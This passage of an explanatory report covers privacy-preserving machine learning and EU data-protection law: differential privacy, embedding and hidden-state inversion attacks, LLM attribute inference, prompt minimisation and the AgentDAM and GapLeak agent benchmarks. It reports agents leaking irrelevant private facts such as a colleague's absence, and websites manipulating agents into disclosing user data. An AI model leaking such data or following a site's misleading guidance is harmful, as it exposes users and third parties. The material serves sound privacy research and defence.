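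Least privilege is less demanding here because it averages over outputs, so it also protects less. The theorem does rule out the most attractive possibility, a useful encoder that reveals almost nothing beyond an uncertain label.

### More records but fewer columns

Differentially private training needs more records than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. In the survey, one person's answer has less effect on the result when more people take part, so less noise is enough to hide it. With 1,000 participants instead of 100,000, the typical noise at ε = 0.1 would be one percentage point. Halving ε while keeping the noise the same takes twice as many people.

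Gathering more records to make a model private conflicts with horizontal minimisation, which collects data on fewer people. A hospital that does this reduces what its model reveals about each patient, but a thief who breaks into its database gets more patients' full records. Staab and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between protection from different attackers.

Removing irrelevant columns helps with both aims. In noisy gradient training, every weight receives its own noise, so the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, while the limit on each patient's gradient stays the same. A logistic regression has one weight per column, so reducing 500 columns to 30, as the Norwegian Tax Authority did, would cut the noise to about a quarter of its length. The model would lose little useful information if the other 470 columns were irrelevant.

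The choice of which columns to drop from a dataset can leak information. If a hospital bases that choice on its patients' records, the analysis behind it must also satisfy differential privacy, or the guarantee no longer covers the whole process. The hospital can avoid this problem by basing the choice on public data or medical knowledge instead.

### Protecting chosen secrets

Differential privacy compares the actual data with data in which one person's record is missing or different. This offers less protection when people's records are related. Bai and colleagues give the example of an infectious disease: if Bob has infected his relatives, their records still provide strong clues about him after his own is removed. A hospital could protect the whole group together, but ε grows in proportion to the group's size, which weakens the guarantee. An algorithm with ε = 0.1 for one person has ε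 = 5 for a group of 50, so changing the group's records can make a result up to about 148 times as likely.

Pufferfish privacy is a framework for such cases. The organisation lists pairs of statements an attacker should not be able to tell apart, such as "Bob has flu" and "Bob does not have flu". It also lists the probability distributions an attacker might assume for the data, including assumptions about how the disease spreads. A release may change the odds between the two statements by a factor of at most e^ε under any of these distributions. If an attacker thinks there is a 20% chance that Bob has flu, a release with ε = 0.1 can raise this to at most 21.6%.

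*Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) explains that differential privacy treats all data as sensitive, whereas Pufferfish lets an organisation reveal some features as long as the chosen secrets stay hidden. Attribute privacy is a version of Pufferfish in which the secret is a fact about the whole dataset, such as the share of an advertisement's audience with a sensitive attribute. It could therefore hide the 90% figure from the survey, which differential privacy is designed to let the researchers publish. Attribute privacy is useful only to an organisation that wants to release something else about the same people.

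Both frameworks share a weakness with censoring: someone has to choose the secrets. Pufferfish also requires a realistic list of distributions, and its guarantee can fail when an organisation releases data more than once. Bai and colleagues show this with a deliberately extreme algorithm that publishes two databases, one real and one made up. Bob always has flu in the first database and not in the second, so the position of the real one depends on whether he has flu. Because the made-up database comes from the distribution that the attacker expects, a single release doesn't reveal which database is real, and the measured leakage about Bob is zero. If the algorithm runs again, it invents a new database but repeats the real one, so the attacker can identify the real database and read everyone's records.

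Bai and colleagues proved that preventing such failures, so that privacy losses add up as they do in differential privacy, requires extra conditions much like those of differential privacy. They recommend starting with an ordinary differentially private algorithm and adjusting its ε for how strongly the records influence one another. In their tests on sequences of related data, this gave much more accurate results than an earlier method. Organisations that want to protect chosen secrets will therefore probably still need differential privacy.

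### Encoders with a formal guarantee

Differential privacy can protect the people whose data trained an encoder, or the person whose record it encodes. Adding noise to the gradients during training protects the people in the training data. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026) cites several models trained this way, including image encoders from 2024 and VaultGemma, a language model from 2025. A hospital that uses such an encoder still has to protect the representations of new patients in some other way.

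*Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) applies the guarantee to a summary of a dataset. The model turns each record into a list of numbers, then condenses all the lists into 128 learned vectors. Changing one record changes at most one list, so the condensing step can limit any one person's influence on the summary. The later layers use only this private summary, so they need no further protection. The guarantee does not cover a new patient's record, which is not part of the dataset.

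Other researchers make the shared representations themselves private. In *Power Mechanism*, Vepakomma and Ponkshe (2025) train an encoder together with a small network that keeps the encoder's output useful for the task. The data holder sends the resulting representations to a server once, and the server can use them with any type of model. They write that no differentially private method existed for sharing such representations, but researchers had developed some for text in 2022 and 2023.

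Those earlier methods for text add noise without considering the task. In *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, El Zein and Henderson (2026) instead let the encoder learn how much noise to add and where. For each text, the encoder produces a probability distribution and shares a random sample from it. Training rewards samples that are useful for the task and penalises the information they carry about the text, as in the information bottleneck. They also removed a standard shortcut in the network that would have let the original representation bypass the noise. At lower noise levels, their model stayed accurate on a common set of language tests.

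To measure privacy, they calculate how much the distributions for different texts differ. The smaller the difference, the harder it is to tell which text produced a sample. They report the largest difference between any two texts in their experiments, but a text unlike any of these could stand out more. They also report a Bayesian version of differential privacy, which compares each text with one drawn at random from the same kind of data. This gives a more realistic picture of typical risk but, unlike ordinary differential privacy, depends on knowing what the data look like.

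## Text embeddings, prompts and AI assistants

Free text is harder to minimise than a table because it can reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. Suppose a patient tells a hospital's chatbot that she has given up sushi and wine until March. Software that looks for names, addresses and diagnoses will find nothing to remove, but most readers will guess that she is pregnant. The hospital could delete columns that act as proxies from a table, but here the proxy is an ordinary sentence that the chatbot may need to answer her question.

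### What a model can guess from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first comprehensive study of how well language models guess personal attributes from text. It used 520 Reddit profiles that people had labelled with eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. GPT-4, the best model, read each user's comments and got 85% of the attributes right on its first guess and 95% within three guesses. Running the text through an anonymiser first did not prevent the guesses.

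People can make such guesses too, so the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the models as speeding up an existing risk. But the models cost about a hundredth as much as human readers and took less than a hundredth of the time, so an attacker could afford to profile a whole forum instead of one person.

In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), a system of GPT-4 agents inferred an average of 86 attributes per Reddit user, with reported accuracies between 85% and 100%. The researchers then entered the attributes of the ten most identifiable users into LinkedIn's search filters to narrow down who they might be. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and far more capable models are now available, so these figures probably understate what an attacker can do today.

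### Recovering text from a search index

A text embedding represents a whole passage as a list of numbers. Encoders for search give similar lists to passages with similar meanings. A hospital can embed all its documents in advance, then embed each question as it arrives and look for the closest match. Many AI assistants find documents this way before they answer. The hospital can rent the search service from another company, which receives only the embeddings and returns the ID of the matching document.

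A company that receives only embeddings, and never the text itself, may still hold recoverable text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) warns that this can happen to organisations that keep only embeddings to comply with a data minimisation policy.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed how an attacker who has an embedding and can use the same encoder might recover the original text. One model, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, makes a first guess. The attacker embeds that guess, and a second model uses the difference between its embedding and the original one to correct the wording. The attacker then repeats the embedding and correction. In one example, a passage about a German painter, the first guess had the wrong town and date of birth, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

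Almost none of the first guesses were exact. After 50 rounds of correction, with several candidate texts in play at each round, the attack recovered 92% of passages of 32 tokens (words or parts of words). With an OpenAI encoder, it recovered 61% of such passages but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. When tested on the opening lines of clinical notes with made-up patient names, the attack recovered only 26% of the extracts exactly, but 89% of the full names.

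Elaasar and Lopes adapted the attack to two newer commercial encoders and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 47% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring capitalisation. With Mistral's encoder, the figures were 32% and 18.5%. They allowed only five rounds of correction, so a more persistent attacker might do better. But the health prompts were not patient records, and many may have followed stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". Elaasar and Lopes did not test how often a model would guess such a prompt without the embedding.

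### When the attacker doesn't know the encoder

Keeping the choice of encoder secret offers limited protection. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes how an attacker with a copy of the searchable documents and a list of candidate encoders can work out which encoder a system uses. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents a method for recovering a text's main content, though not its exact wording, from its embedding. The method works with any encoder the attacker can query, without training a new model for each one.

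Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, attacked embeddings from an encoder that the attacker neither knows nor can query. They trained a network to translate these embeddings into those of a familiar encoder, using two collections of embeddings that had no texts in common. As in censoring, the training includes an adversary. The adversary is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. The translator must also preserve the distances between texts, and translating an embedding there and back must recover the original. Different encoders apparently arrange meanings in a similar way, since the method could not work otherwise.

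On general text, the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 to the translation in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair of encoders. Medical records were harder. For each record, the attacker picked ten diseases from a list of 2,673 and succeeded if at least one was right. The attacker succeeded on 9% to 36% of records when the two encoders came from different base models. When they came from the same base model, the attacker did better without translating, succeeding on up to 98% of records.

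With the best pair of encoders, the attack also revealed some information from 80% of a sample of 50 company emails, as judged by another language model. The attack needs a large collection of embeddings, though. In one test, the translator found the right match 81% of the time after training on 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder, but only 1% of the time with 10,000.

### A language model's internal states

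A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. In split inference, a phone sends these states to a server in place of the words. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that in the usual type of language model, two different prompts almost never produce the same state at the last token.

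The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, the polynomial w² − 2 is zero at only two points, and a random w will practically never equal either. Nikolaou and colleagues constructed weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. A model with random starting weights therefore gives the two prompts different states with probability one. They also showed that a finite number of ordinary training steps cannot change this.

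Researchers compared the states of 100,000 prompts in several models, which makes about five billion pairs, and found no two alike. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also found no matches in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, even after rounding the states to 8 bits.

The theorem shows that the states determine the prompt, but not that anyone can work it out. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes efficient computation as the remaining difficulty. Nikolaou and colleagues solved it for an attacker who has the state at every position, which is what a phone sends when it shares the work of running a model with a server. Their algorithm tries possible first tokens until one produces the observed state, then repeats this for each later token. It recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, in an average of 28 seconds. Nikolaou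 and colleagues left recovery from the last state alone to future work.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that a system that stores or transmits hidden states is effectively handling a lossless copy of the user's input. Noise can change this, because different states may be very close together. The algorithm that recovers the input is guaranteed to work only if the noise is less than half the distance between the states of the closest candidate tokens.

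### Noise, secret keys and deleted embeddings

Morris and colleagues tested adding random noise to every number in an embedding as a defence against text reconstruction. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 reduced search quality by only about 2%, while the score for reconstructed text fell to 13% of its original value. With ten times as much noise, search almost entirely stopped working.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, studied an attacker who, unlike the earlier one, had prepared for the noise. The original attack does badly partly because the system also adds noise to the embedding of every guess, so the attacker compares two noisy embeddings. Wang and colleagues first trained a network to remove the noise, using a statistical formula that estimates the remaining error without clean embeddings. The attacker needs to know how strong the noise is, but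 can estimate this by submitting the same text about ten times.

The table shows their results with noise of 0.01 and two encoders. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how many words and short phrases the reconstruction shares with the original.

| Attack | BLEU, GTR encoder | BLEU, GTE encoder |
|---|---|---|
| No noise on the embeddings | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Noise, attacker trained on clean embeddings | 0.13 | 0.08 |
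| Noise, attacker trained on noisy embeddings | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Noise, attacker removes noise first | 0.49 | 0.32 |

Removing the noise first let the attack reach 72% to 78% of the score possible without noise. Against GTR, the attack still scored 0.40 when the noise was twice as strong as in its training.

Noise this weak could hardly hide much. If two unrelated texts have embeddings about 1 apart, noise of 0.01 in that direction will not make them hard to tell apart, which is also why search keeps working. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) likewise reports that search stays effective only when the noise is minimal. According to *SHARD* (2026), newer defences aim the noise at chosen concepts or train a network to remove information that would help reconstruct the text. One of them, EntroGuard, protects against trained attackers but makes the ranking of search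 results less exact.

Rotating all the embeddings with a secret matrix avoids this problem because it leaves the distances between them unchanged, but an attacker who obtains the matrix can reverse the rotation. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) rotated 500 embeddings with a random matrix, which reduced a reconstruction score from 0.21 to 0.07. Reversing the rotation with the matrix, which an attacker could take from the server's configuration files, returned the score to 0.22. Multiplying every embedding by a secret number is weaker, since many encoders produce vectors of a standard length and an attacker can rescale them to that length. Even without the matrix, an attacker may be able to undo a rotation using a few known pairs of texts and embeddings, or translate the embeddings as Jha and colleagues did.

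The *Ghost Vectors* test used embeddings that a database had supposedly deleted. Some databases only mark an embedding as deleted and leave its numbers in storage, where an attacker can still find them. A hospital that deletes a patient's record may therefore still hold a recoverable version of it. *Ghost Vectors* proposes encrypting embeddings and regularly destroying old keys, so that leftover copies become unreadable.

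Concept erasure could remove one named attribute from an embedding, but it is designed to preserve everything else in the text.

### Removing details from a prompt

Users can also remove details before sending text to a model. Redaction replaces a detail with a label, such as "[CITY]" for "Leeds". Abstraction replaces it with something vaguer, such as "a city in England", much as coarsening does for values in a table.

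In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) looked for the least revealing version of a prompt that still gets a good answer. Ganesh and colleagues posed a similar problem for tables, using model error instead of answer quality. Each detail can be redacted, abstracted or kept, so a prompt with three details has 27 versions and one with ten has 59,049.

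A user might write, "I'm Maria Keller, a nurse in Leeds. Can my landlord keep my deposit?" GPT-4o first marks the name, job and city as personal details. The method tries redacting and abstracting each one separately, and keeps a detail unchanged if both make the answer worse. It then starts with the most heavily redacted version and restores information one step at a time. With all three details redacted, the answer fails because the prompt doesn't show which country's law applies, but it may pass if "Leeds" is replaced with "a city in England". The search stops at the first version that passes, which would then have the name and job redacted and the city abstracted. If the answer contains a placeholder for her name, software on her side can put the name back.

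The method decides which version to try next using a small model trained to judge which of two versions is more private. This model agreed with human raters 71% of the time, and 89% of the time when at least four-fifths of the raters agreed. For open-ended prompts, GPT-4o judged whether the new answer was as good as the original. For multiple-choice questions, the model answering them had to be correct five times in a row.

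Zhou and colleagues tested nine models on 315 messages from real chatbot conversations and 218 medical and legal multiple-choice questions. The table shows what happened to the personal details for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | Conversations: redacted | Abstracted | Kept | Multiple choice: redacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.6 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 98.0 |
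| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 14.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9 | 12.0 | 18.1 | 91.7 |
| Exaone Deep 32B | 60.4 | 17.4 | 22.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 19.3 | 11.0 | 69.7 | 32.1 |

The strongest models needed very few of the details. The smallest kept most of them, perhaps partly because any change in wording easily disrupts a weak model's answers. Small models often run on the user's own device, where keeping the details is less risky. The results for multiple-choice questions probably overstate how well the method works, since Zhou and colleagues used only questions that every model had already answered correctly five times. Some models may also have seen these questions in training.

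### Redaction, abstraction and rewriting

Redaction protected the details better than abstraction. When two other language models tried to guess the original wording, they recovered 3% to 8% of redacted details and 6% to 15% of abstracted ones, depending on the dataset. In one set of conversations, an attacker's success rate at finding names fell from 90% with the original text to zero. For occupations, it fell from 85% to 8%. Some occupations could still be found, presumably because the rest of a message often gives clues about someone's work.

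These attacks targeted only details that GPT-4o had marked, so a message about sushi and wine could pass the test with every marked detail hidden and still reveal a pregnancy. A language model that rewrote the whole message could in principle remove such clues, but only if it recognised them. People have trouble with this too. In a study that Zhou and colleagues cite, users underestimated what models can infer and often chose ineffective changes, such as paraphrasing.

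The search also can't protect a user directly, because it compares each new answer with the answer to the original prompt. If the target model runs in the cloud, its provider has already received the full prompt. To prevent this, a model on the user's device would have to predict which details are unnecessary before sending anything.

Zhou and colleagues had all nine models make this prediction in one step. Most of their choices revealed more than the versions the search had found for GPT-5. The models tended to choose abstraction over redaction, even when told that redaction gave more protection. On the medical questions, nearly all their predictions revealed more than necessary. In some conversations, however, a model hid more than the search had and the answer still passed, so the search does not always find the true minimum.

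### Assistants that decide what to disclose

An AI agent can read a user's emails, open websites, and fill in forms or post messages on the user's behalf, and the user may never see the text before it is sent. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents disclose only what a task requires. Its 246 tasks take place on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and a site for software developers. Each task comes with an invented conversation or document that mixes useful information with irrelevant private facts.

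In one example, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code, using a chat that also mentioned that someone called Rachel would soon be away. The agent approved the code as asked, but included Rachel's absence in its comment. GPT-4o checked every action for leaks like this.

The researchers then added instructions for the agent explaining what counts as sensitive, with examples of how to leave it out. The table gives the results in percent.

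| Model | Tasks with a leak, before | After | Tasks completed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9 | 17.9 | 34.1 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36.2 | 8.5 | 45.5 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2 | 10.6 | 48.0 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8 | 7.7 | 33.3 | 29.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8 | 6.1 | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8 | 6.5 | 35.0 | 30.9 |

These models are from 2023 and 2024, and none completed half the tasks. An agent that gets stuck early has fewer chances to leak data, so the lower leak rates may partly reflect unfinished tasks. Current agents are much more capable, and the figures don't show how often they would leak.

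Most leaks occurred when the agent had to write at length. At least one model leaked something in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. The new instructions reduced the number of forum-post tasks with a leak from 89 to 18. Asking GPT-4o to remove unnecessary information before the agent started did not work well, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that models are poor at identifying what information a task needs.

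Unlike *AgentDAM*, which contains no attackers, *GapLeak* (2026) studies websites that try to obtain more information than they should. An agent that lacks information it needs to finish its task may look for it in sources the user did not authorise. A site can then use misleading guidance to get the agent to disclose what it has collected. For example, a booking form might require a "reference number" that appears only in the user's medical letters. Instructing agents to use as little data as possible only partly reduced such disclosures, and the agents completed fewer tasks.

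*GapLeak* attributes this to the difference between what an agent may use and what it can reach. Saltzer and Schroeder's original principle of least privilege restricted what a program could reach. AirGapAgent, an earlier design that the paper discusses, comes closer to that principle by using a second language model to filter the user's data, so the agent receives only what the current task requires. However, the filter can make the same mistakes about what is necessary as the models in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

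### Appropriate disclosure instead of the least disclosure

Some researchers judge assistants by a different standard, contextual integrity. In this theory, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, a disclosure is acceptable if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. These norms depend on the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and on the terms under which it is passed on. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

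Data minimisation and social norms often permit the same disclosures, but they can conflict. An assistant that cancels dinner with a close friend might mention that the user's child has a fever. Data minimisation would leave this out because the friend doesn't need to know it, but mentioning it is appropriate between friends, and a bare cancellation might seem cold. Conversely, an insurer may need a customer's diagnosis to set an accurate price. If the assistant found the diagnosis in a confidential message from the customer's doctor, passing it on could still violate the norms under which the doctor sent it.

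Contextual integrity also depends on the recipient, which a count of redacted details does not measure. The remark about sushi and wine is ordinary in a message to a midwife but risky in one to an employer.

Its disadvantage is that somebody has to establish what the norms are. Zharmagambetov and colleagues describe earlier tests in which language models judged whether revealing a fact would be socially appropriate in a given situation. In *AgentDAM* they instead fixed the task and listed the irrelevant facts in advance, which makes a leak easier to identify. People disagree even about simple privacy judgements. Zhou and colleagues asked at least five raters which of two versions of a message was more private, and in more than half of the cases fewer than 80% of the raters agreed. An assistant would also have to decide whose expectations count when it writes about someone other than its user,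 as in the comment about Rachel.

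## What the law requires and how it is changing

The GDPR requires an organisation to show that it needed the data for its purpose, but does not prescribe any of the methods described so far. Regulators and courts check this need case by case. Most of their decisions concern databases, web forms and advertising, so applying them to encoders and trained models takes some interpretation.

### What counts as necessary

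Data passes a necessity test only if less intrusive data would not achieve the same purpose. In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million over its use of citizenship data for childcare benefits. A foreign parent's claim depended on lawful residence in the Netherlands, and a second nationality had been irrelevant since 2014. In 2018 the administration still had a second nationality on file for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens. It also used applicants' nationality in a model that selected risky applications, and in its search for organised fraud. The authority found that the administration did not need the data for any of this, and called the processing unlawful and discriminatory.

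The French rail company SNCF Connect required customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online, so that it could address them in the customary way. In *Mousse* (C-394/23), decided in January 2025, the EU Court of Justice held that selling a ticket does not require this, because the company could use a greeting that suits everyone. Some night trains have carriages reserved for one sex, but the company could ask only the passengers concerned. Tran and Fioretto's method similarly requests a feature only from people whose result could depend on it. The Court added that customers' right to object later has no bearing on whether the data were necessary.

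In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21), decided in October 2024, the privacy campaigner Maximilian Schrems complained that Meta had combined data about his activity on and off Facebook to choose advertisements for him. The Court held that data minimisation forbids a social network from using all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without any time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. It left the details to the Austrian courts.

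### How much accuracy justifies more data?

None of these rulings establishes how much extra accuracy justifies collecting more data. In *Mousse* the Court asked whether the company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" in a less intrusive way. A strict reading of this test would favour large datasets, because a model trained on less data that makes even one more mistake per thousand people is slightly less effective.

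Other parts of the law favour using less data. Many companies rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that lets them process data without consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, describes the test for it in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and people's interests and rights must not outweigh it. When assessing necessity, regulators should also check whether the amount of personal data is proportionate to the interest. A company that uses more data for a tiny gain in accuracy could therefore fail the test, even if no smaller dataset would give the same accuracy.

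Better performance can help show that processing data is necessary. In *Huber* (C-524/06), a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals, the Court accepted that such a register could be necessary if it helped authorities apply residence law more effectively. It also held that producing statistics did not require data on named individuals.

A model's purpose probably matters more than any fixed percentage of lost accuracy. If a smaller table lowers accuracy by two percentage points, a hospital that screens 10,000 patients gets 200 more wrong predictions, some of which may be missed diagnoses. For a bank choosing whom to call about a savings account, the same loss means 200 more badly chosen calls. The hospital has a much better argument for the larger table, though it would have to explain why each extra column helps. Ganesh and colleagues' α, the largest acceptable loss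 of quality, is a convenient way to record such a decision, but no regulator has to accept the figure.

### Sensitive facts that the data only imply

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special categories of data, such as health and ethnic origin, unless an exception applies. In *OT* (C-184/20), decided in August 2022, the EU Court of Justice extended this protection to facts that others can infer. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The declarations could include the name of a spouse or partner, and the Court held that publishing this name counts as processing sensitive data because it can reveal a person's sexual orientation. It also found that putting such details online was not strictly necessary to prevent corruption, and that a lack of staff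 to check every declaration did not justify doing so.

Data can count as sensitive even when the inference drawn from it is uncertain. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, October 2024), the EU Court of Justice held that customers' orders for non-prescription medicines from a pharmacy selling through Amazon were health data, even though a customer might be buying for someone else.

These rulings give leakage a legal meaning but set no threshold for it. If a probe recovers patients' ethnicity from an X-ray representation 95% of the time, that is strong evidence that the representation reveals sensitive data. The legal position is much less clear if the probe is right 55% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time. If every weak correlation counted, almost any detailed record would be sensitive. Sex and age are not special categories, so leaking them does not trigger Article 9, though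 the data may still be personal.

### When a representation is personal data

Data are personal if someone can identify the individual, so the same data can be personal for one recipient but not for another. The leading case began with the collapse of a Spanish bank in 2017. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, with the identifying details replaced, and kept the information needed to restore them.

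The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) concerned comments that an EU agency had collected and passed to Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them simply because they expressed personal opinions. But pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the people. The agency still had to tell people who would receive their data, from the moment it collected the data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The case fell under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which the Court interprets in the same way as the GDPR.

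A hospital that sends representations to a research company is in a similar position. It holds the original records and knows whose they are, so the representations remain personal data for the hospital. Whether they are personal data for the company depends on the means of identification it could realistically use. In *Breyer* (C-582/14), an earlier case, the Court disregarded means that are illegal or that would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

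The effort needed to identify someone from data can fall quickly. An embedding of a clinical note may have looked anonymous in 2020, but Morris and colleagues later recovered most of the patients' full names from such embeddings. A company with the same encoder and a list of likely patients could also compute representations of those patients and look for matches. An assessment made when a hospital first shared the data may therefore become outdated.

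Censoring and concept erasure were designed to hide particular attributes, not to make data anonymous. A face template can hide gender almost completely and still identify someone, which makes it personal data. Conversely, a list of numbers that nobody can trace to a patient may be anonymous even if it shows that the patient was a woman.

### When a trained model is anonymous

Regulators have also disagreed about whether models store personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not. The EDPB took a stricter view in its December 2024 opinion and said that authorities should judge each model individually.

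Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from it, or that its answers could reveal such data, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Privacy-Web's *Hoe verhoudt de AVG zich tot AI-toepassingen*, a Dutch summary of the EDPB's opinion, says some models can never pass, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice.

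Organisations have to document their evidence. The EDPB opinion's non-exhaustive list includes steps to limit the personal data used in training, make people less identifiable, prevent extraction and test the model's resistance to attacks. Differential privacy fits this list well, but the opinion sets no maximum ε, and an organisation could choose one so high that the guarantee offers very little protection.

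The test leaves out much of what attribute inference can reveal. Jayaraman and Evans's model helped an attacker guess the ethnicity of people who were not in its training data. Such a model might count as anonymous because it reveals a pattern rather than anyone's record. But once someone applies the pattern to a named patient, the guess is personal data about that patient.

A related question is what happens if a company trained its model unlawfully. The EDPB distinguishes three situations:

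- If the model still contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators decide case by case whether the earlier breach makes the later use unlawful.
- If another organisation uses such a model, it should first make an appropriate check that the developer did not break the law. A hospital that buys a ready-made X-ray encoder might ask where the images came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach.
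- If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its later use. The GDPR still applies to the data of new patients.

Companies benefit from anonymisation under the third rule, but the rule does not make the original collection lawful. Regulators can still act against the company that carried it out.

### Which duties the technical methods can help meet

The duties a method can help with depend on the point at which it takes effect. The table shows this for the hospital and its cloud provider.

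| Method | What it can help the hospital show | What the hospital must still justify |
|---|---|---|
| Coarsening on the patient's own device | That it collected no more detail than it needed | Collecting the coarse data |
| Censoring or erasure at the hospital | That the provider received less than the full record | Collecting and keeping the full record |
| Training with differential privacy | That the finished model reveals little about any one patient | Collecting the full records and giving them to the provider |

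All three may also count as security measures and as data protection by design, which Article 25 requires. But if a hospital never needed to know its patients' religion, hiding it with an encoder or training a differentially private model does not make collecting it lawful. The patients also keep their rights to be told about the processing and to see their data. These rights apply to the hospital's original records, as the Court's reasoning about the Spanish shareholders confirms.

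Censoring a sensitive attribute can increase data collection, because training the encoder requires that attribute. If the attribute is ethnicity, the hospital would need an exception under Article 9 to collect it.

### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

The same conflict arises when an organisation checks whether its model treats people fairly. To compare error rates for two ethnic groups, it has to know, or estimate, who belongs to each. Deleting data on ethnicity may leave proxies for it in place while making the resulting discrimination harder to detect.

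The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, created an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Its original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, process special categories of data when this was strictly necessary for that purpose and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The provider had to restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended.

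In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this exception to a new Article 4a, extending it to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and requiring only that the processing be necessary. The other institutions accepted a wider scope but restored the strict necessity test. Member states confirmed the deal on the AI Act amendments on 13 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The amendments have been in force since July, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

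The condition about synthetic data may be easier to meet than it sounds. Synthetic records tend to hide disparities, as in the audit study *Access Denied*, which is a reason to use real ones. Such audits also seem to work with few other features, so an organisation could keep ethnicity in a separate, well-protected test set with only a few other columns and delete it after the audit. This doesn't remove the conflict, but it exposes far fewer people than adding ethnicity to every record.

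Regulators remain cautious about using special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides on the reforms, lists a call for strict limits on this use.

### What the Commission proposed for the GDPR

The AI Act amendments were one part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission presented on 19 November 2025. The other part, still under negotiation, would change the GDPR and related laws. Three of its proposals matter most for data minimisation.

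The Commission wanted to change the definition of personal data so that information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual. This resembles the ruling on pseudonymised comments, but the two EU data protection authorities objected. White reports that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

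A new Article 88c would have stated that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. According to the accompanying explanation in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), all the other conditions for legitimate interest would still apply. The explanation also mentions safeguards such as an unconditional right to object and privacy-preserving training techniques.

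The Commission's last proposal was an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that end up in training sets by accident. A company that collects millions of web pages will inevitably collect some statements about people's health or religion. The exception would apply if the company tries to avoid such data and removes any it finds.

Supporters said these changes would settle questions that make AI development legally risky. *Digital Regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Osborne Clarke, welcomed them as clarifications that would increase legal certainty without fundamentally reversing policy. Critics saw a much larger change. Duffy (2026) notes in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* that 127 organisations criticised the plans in an open letter.

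### How governments changed their position during 2026

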